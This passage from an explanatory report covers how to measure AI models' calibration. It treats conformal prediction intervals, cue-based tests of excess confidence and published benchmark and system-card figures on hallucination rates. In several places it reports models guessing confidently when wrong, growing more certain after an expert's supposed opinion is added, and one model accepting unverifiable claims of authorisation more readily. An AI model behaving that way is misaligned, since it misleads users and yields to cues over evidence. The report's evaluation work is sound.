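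The study also illustrates how calibration can fail in a new population. Before any shuffling, intervals designed to cover 80% of durations covered 77%, and those designed to cover 95% covered 94%. The test cases came later than the cases used to set the interval width, and their average duration was 101 minutes, up from 90. A change in the factory's work is a likely reason for the shortfall.

This basic method gives every case an interval of the same width, so it cannot explain why the model is less certain about one case than another. Il Idrissi and colleagues also use versions whose width varies with the input, and divide the width among the features using Shapley values. They train a separate model for each subset of features, which avoids unnatural combinations but requires 262,144 models for 18 features. Sampling 100 random orders of the features reduces this to at most 1,800. They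 also try a variant that divides each interaction in proportion to the features' individual values. If both methods rank the features similarly, they take this as a sign that the result does not depend on the method.

An outside evaluator can still adapt the shuffling test to a frontier model. For multiple-choice questions, a set of options that contains the right answer 95% of the time replaces the interval. The evaluator can build these sets from the model's stated probabilities, choose the cut-off on questions without the cue, then add the cue and rebuild the sets with the same cut-off. If the average set shrinks from 2.4 options to 1.3 and the share of sets containing the right answer falls from 95% to 80%, the cue has made the model more certain without justification.

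### Published figures for frontier models

Some public benchmarks already compare stated confidence with accuracy. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors, introduced Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page gives each model's accuracy and, for most models, a calibration error, the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy.

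In late November 2026, the most accurate model on the benchmark had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39 points, so its average stated confidence could have been as high as 94%. Two models with almost the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, had calibration errors of 20 and 51 points. When the benchmark first appeared, models typically had accuracies below 10% and calibration errors above 80 points.

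Those early figures partly reflect how the organisers chose the questions. Human reviewers considered a question only after several frontier models had failed to answer it correctly. If a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions at 90% confidence, it gets about 100 wrong, and on a test made of those 100 it would have 90% confidence and zero accuracy. The organisers did not use newer models to select the questions, but those models may make some of the same mistakes as the older ones.

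Wrong labels make a model look more overconfident than it is. According to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, a 2025 investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the benchmark's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. The benchmark's team partly replicated the finding, and a revised version of the questions followed in September 2026. Errors on that scale would also distort the excess-confidence test. If 30% of labels were wrong and never matched the model's answers, the textbook passage's accuracy gain of 0.25 would shrink to 0.175, and a fully justified passage would appear to cause excess confidence of 0.075.

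Another evaluation, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), measures guessing with factual questions that models can decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. At the start of November 2026, the rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high reasoning effort. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

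This rate differs from the chance that an answer is wrong. A model with 90% right answers, 5% wrong ones and 5% refusals has a hallucination rate of 50%, and so does a model with 10% right, 45% wrong and 45% refusals. The benchmark's net score rises with right answers and falls with wrong ones. If the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Gemini 4 Carbon's score of 54 implies that about 59% of its answers were right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort had more right answers, 68%, but its score of 46 implies that about 22% of its answers were wrong.

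Developers publish similar rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card for the earlier Mythos Preview, reports that 12.1% of answers on a multilingual test were wrong and 55.2% were "unsure", and describes the model as well calibrated. Those two figures cannot establish calibration, which requires comparing the model's stated confidence with how often its answers were right.

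None of these rates identifies the inputs responsible. AA-Omniscience divides its results by subject and, for software questions, by programming language. This can show whether a model guesses more about law than about medicine, but not whether it guesses more when a question names an expert or contains a confident suggestion. The Anthropic card gives a more relevant result, that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, but this measures what the model agrees to do rather than how sure it is of an answer.

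An evaluator can use the same questions to look for causes. Artificial Analysis (2025) offers a public subset of AA-Omniscience, and net scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991 across 86 models. The evaluator can ask each question with and without a cue, here an expert's supposed opinion, request a stated confidence each time, and calculate the cue's excess. Adding the cue doesn't change the question's label. Refusals and replies without a readable confidence each need a separate count.
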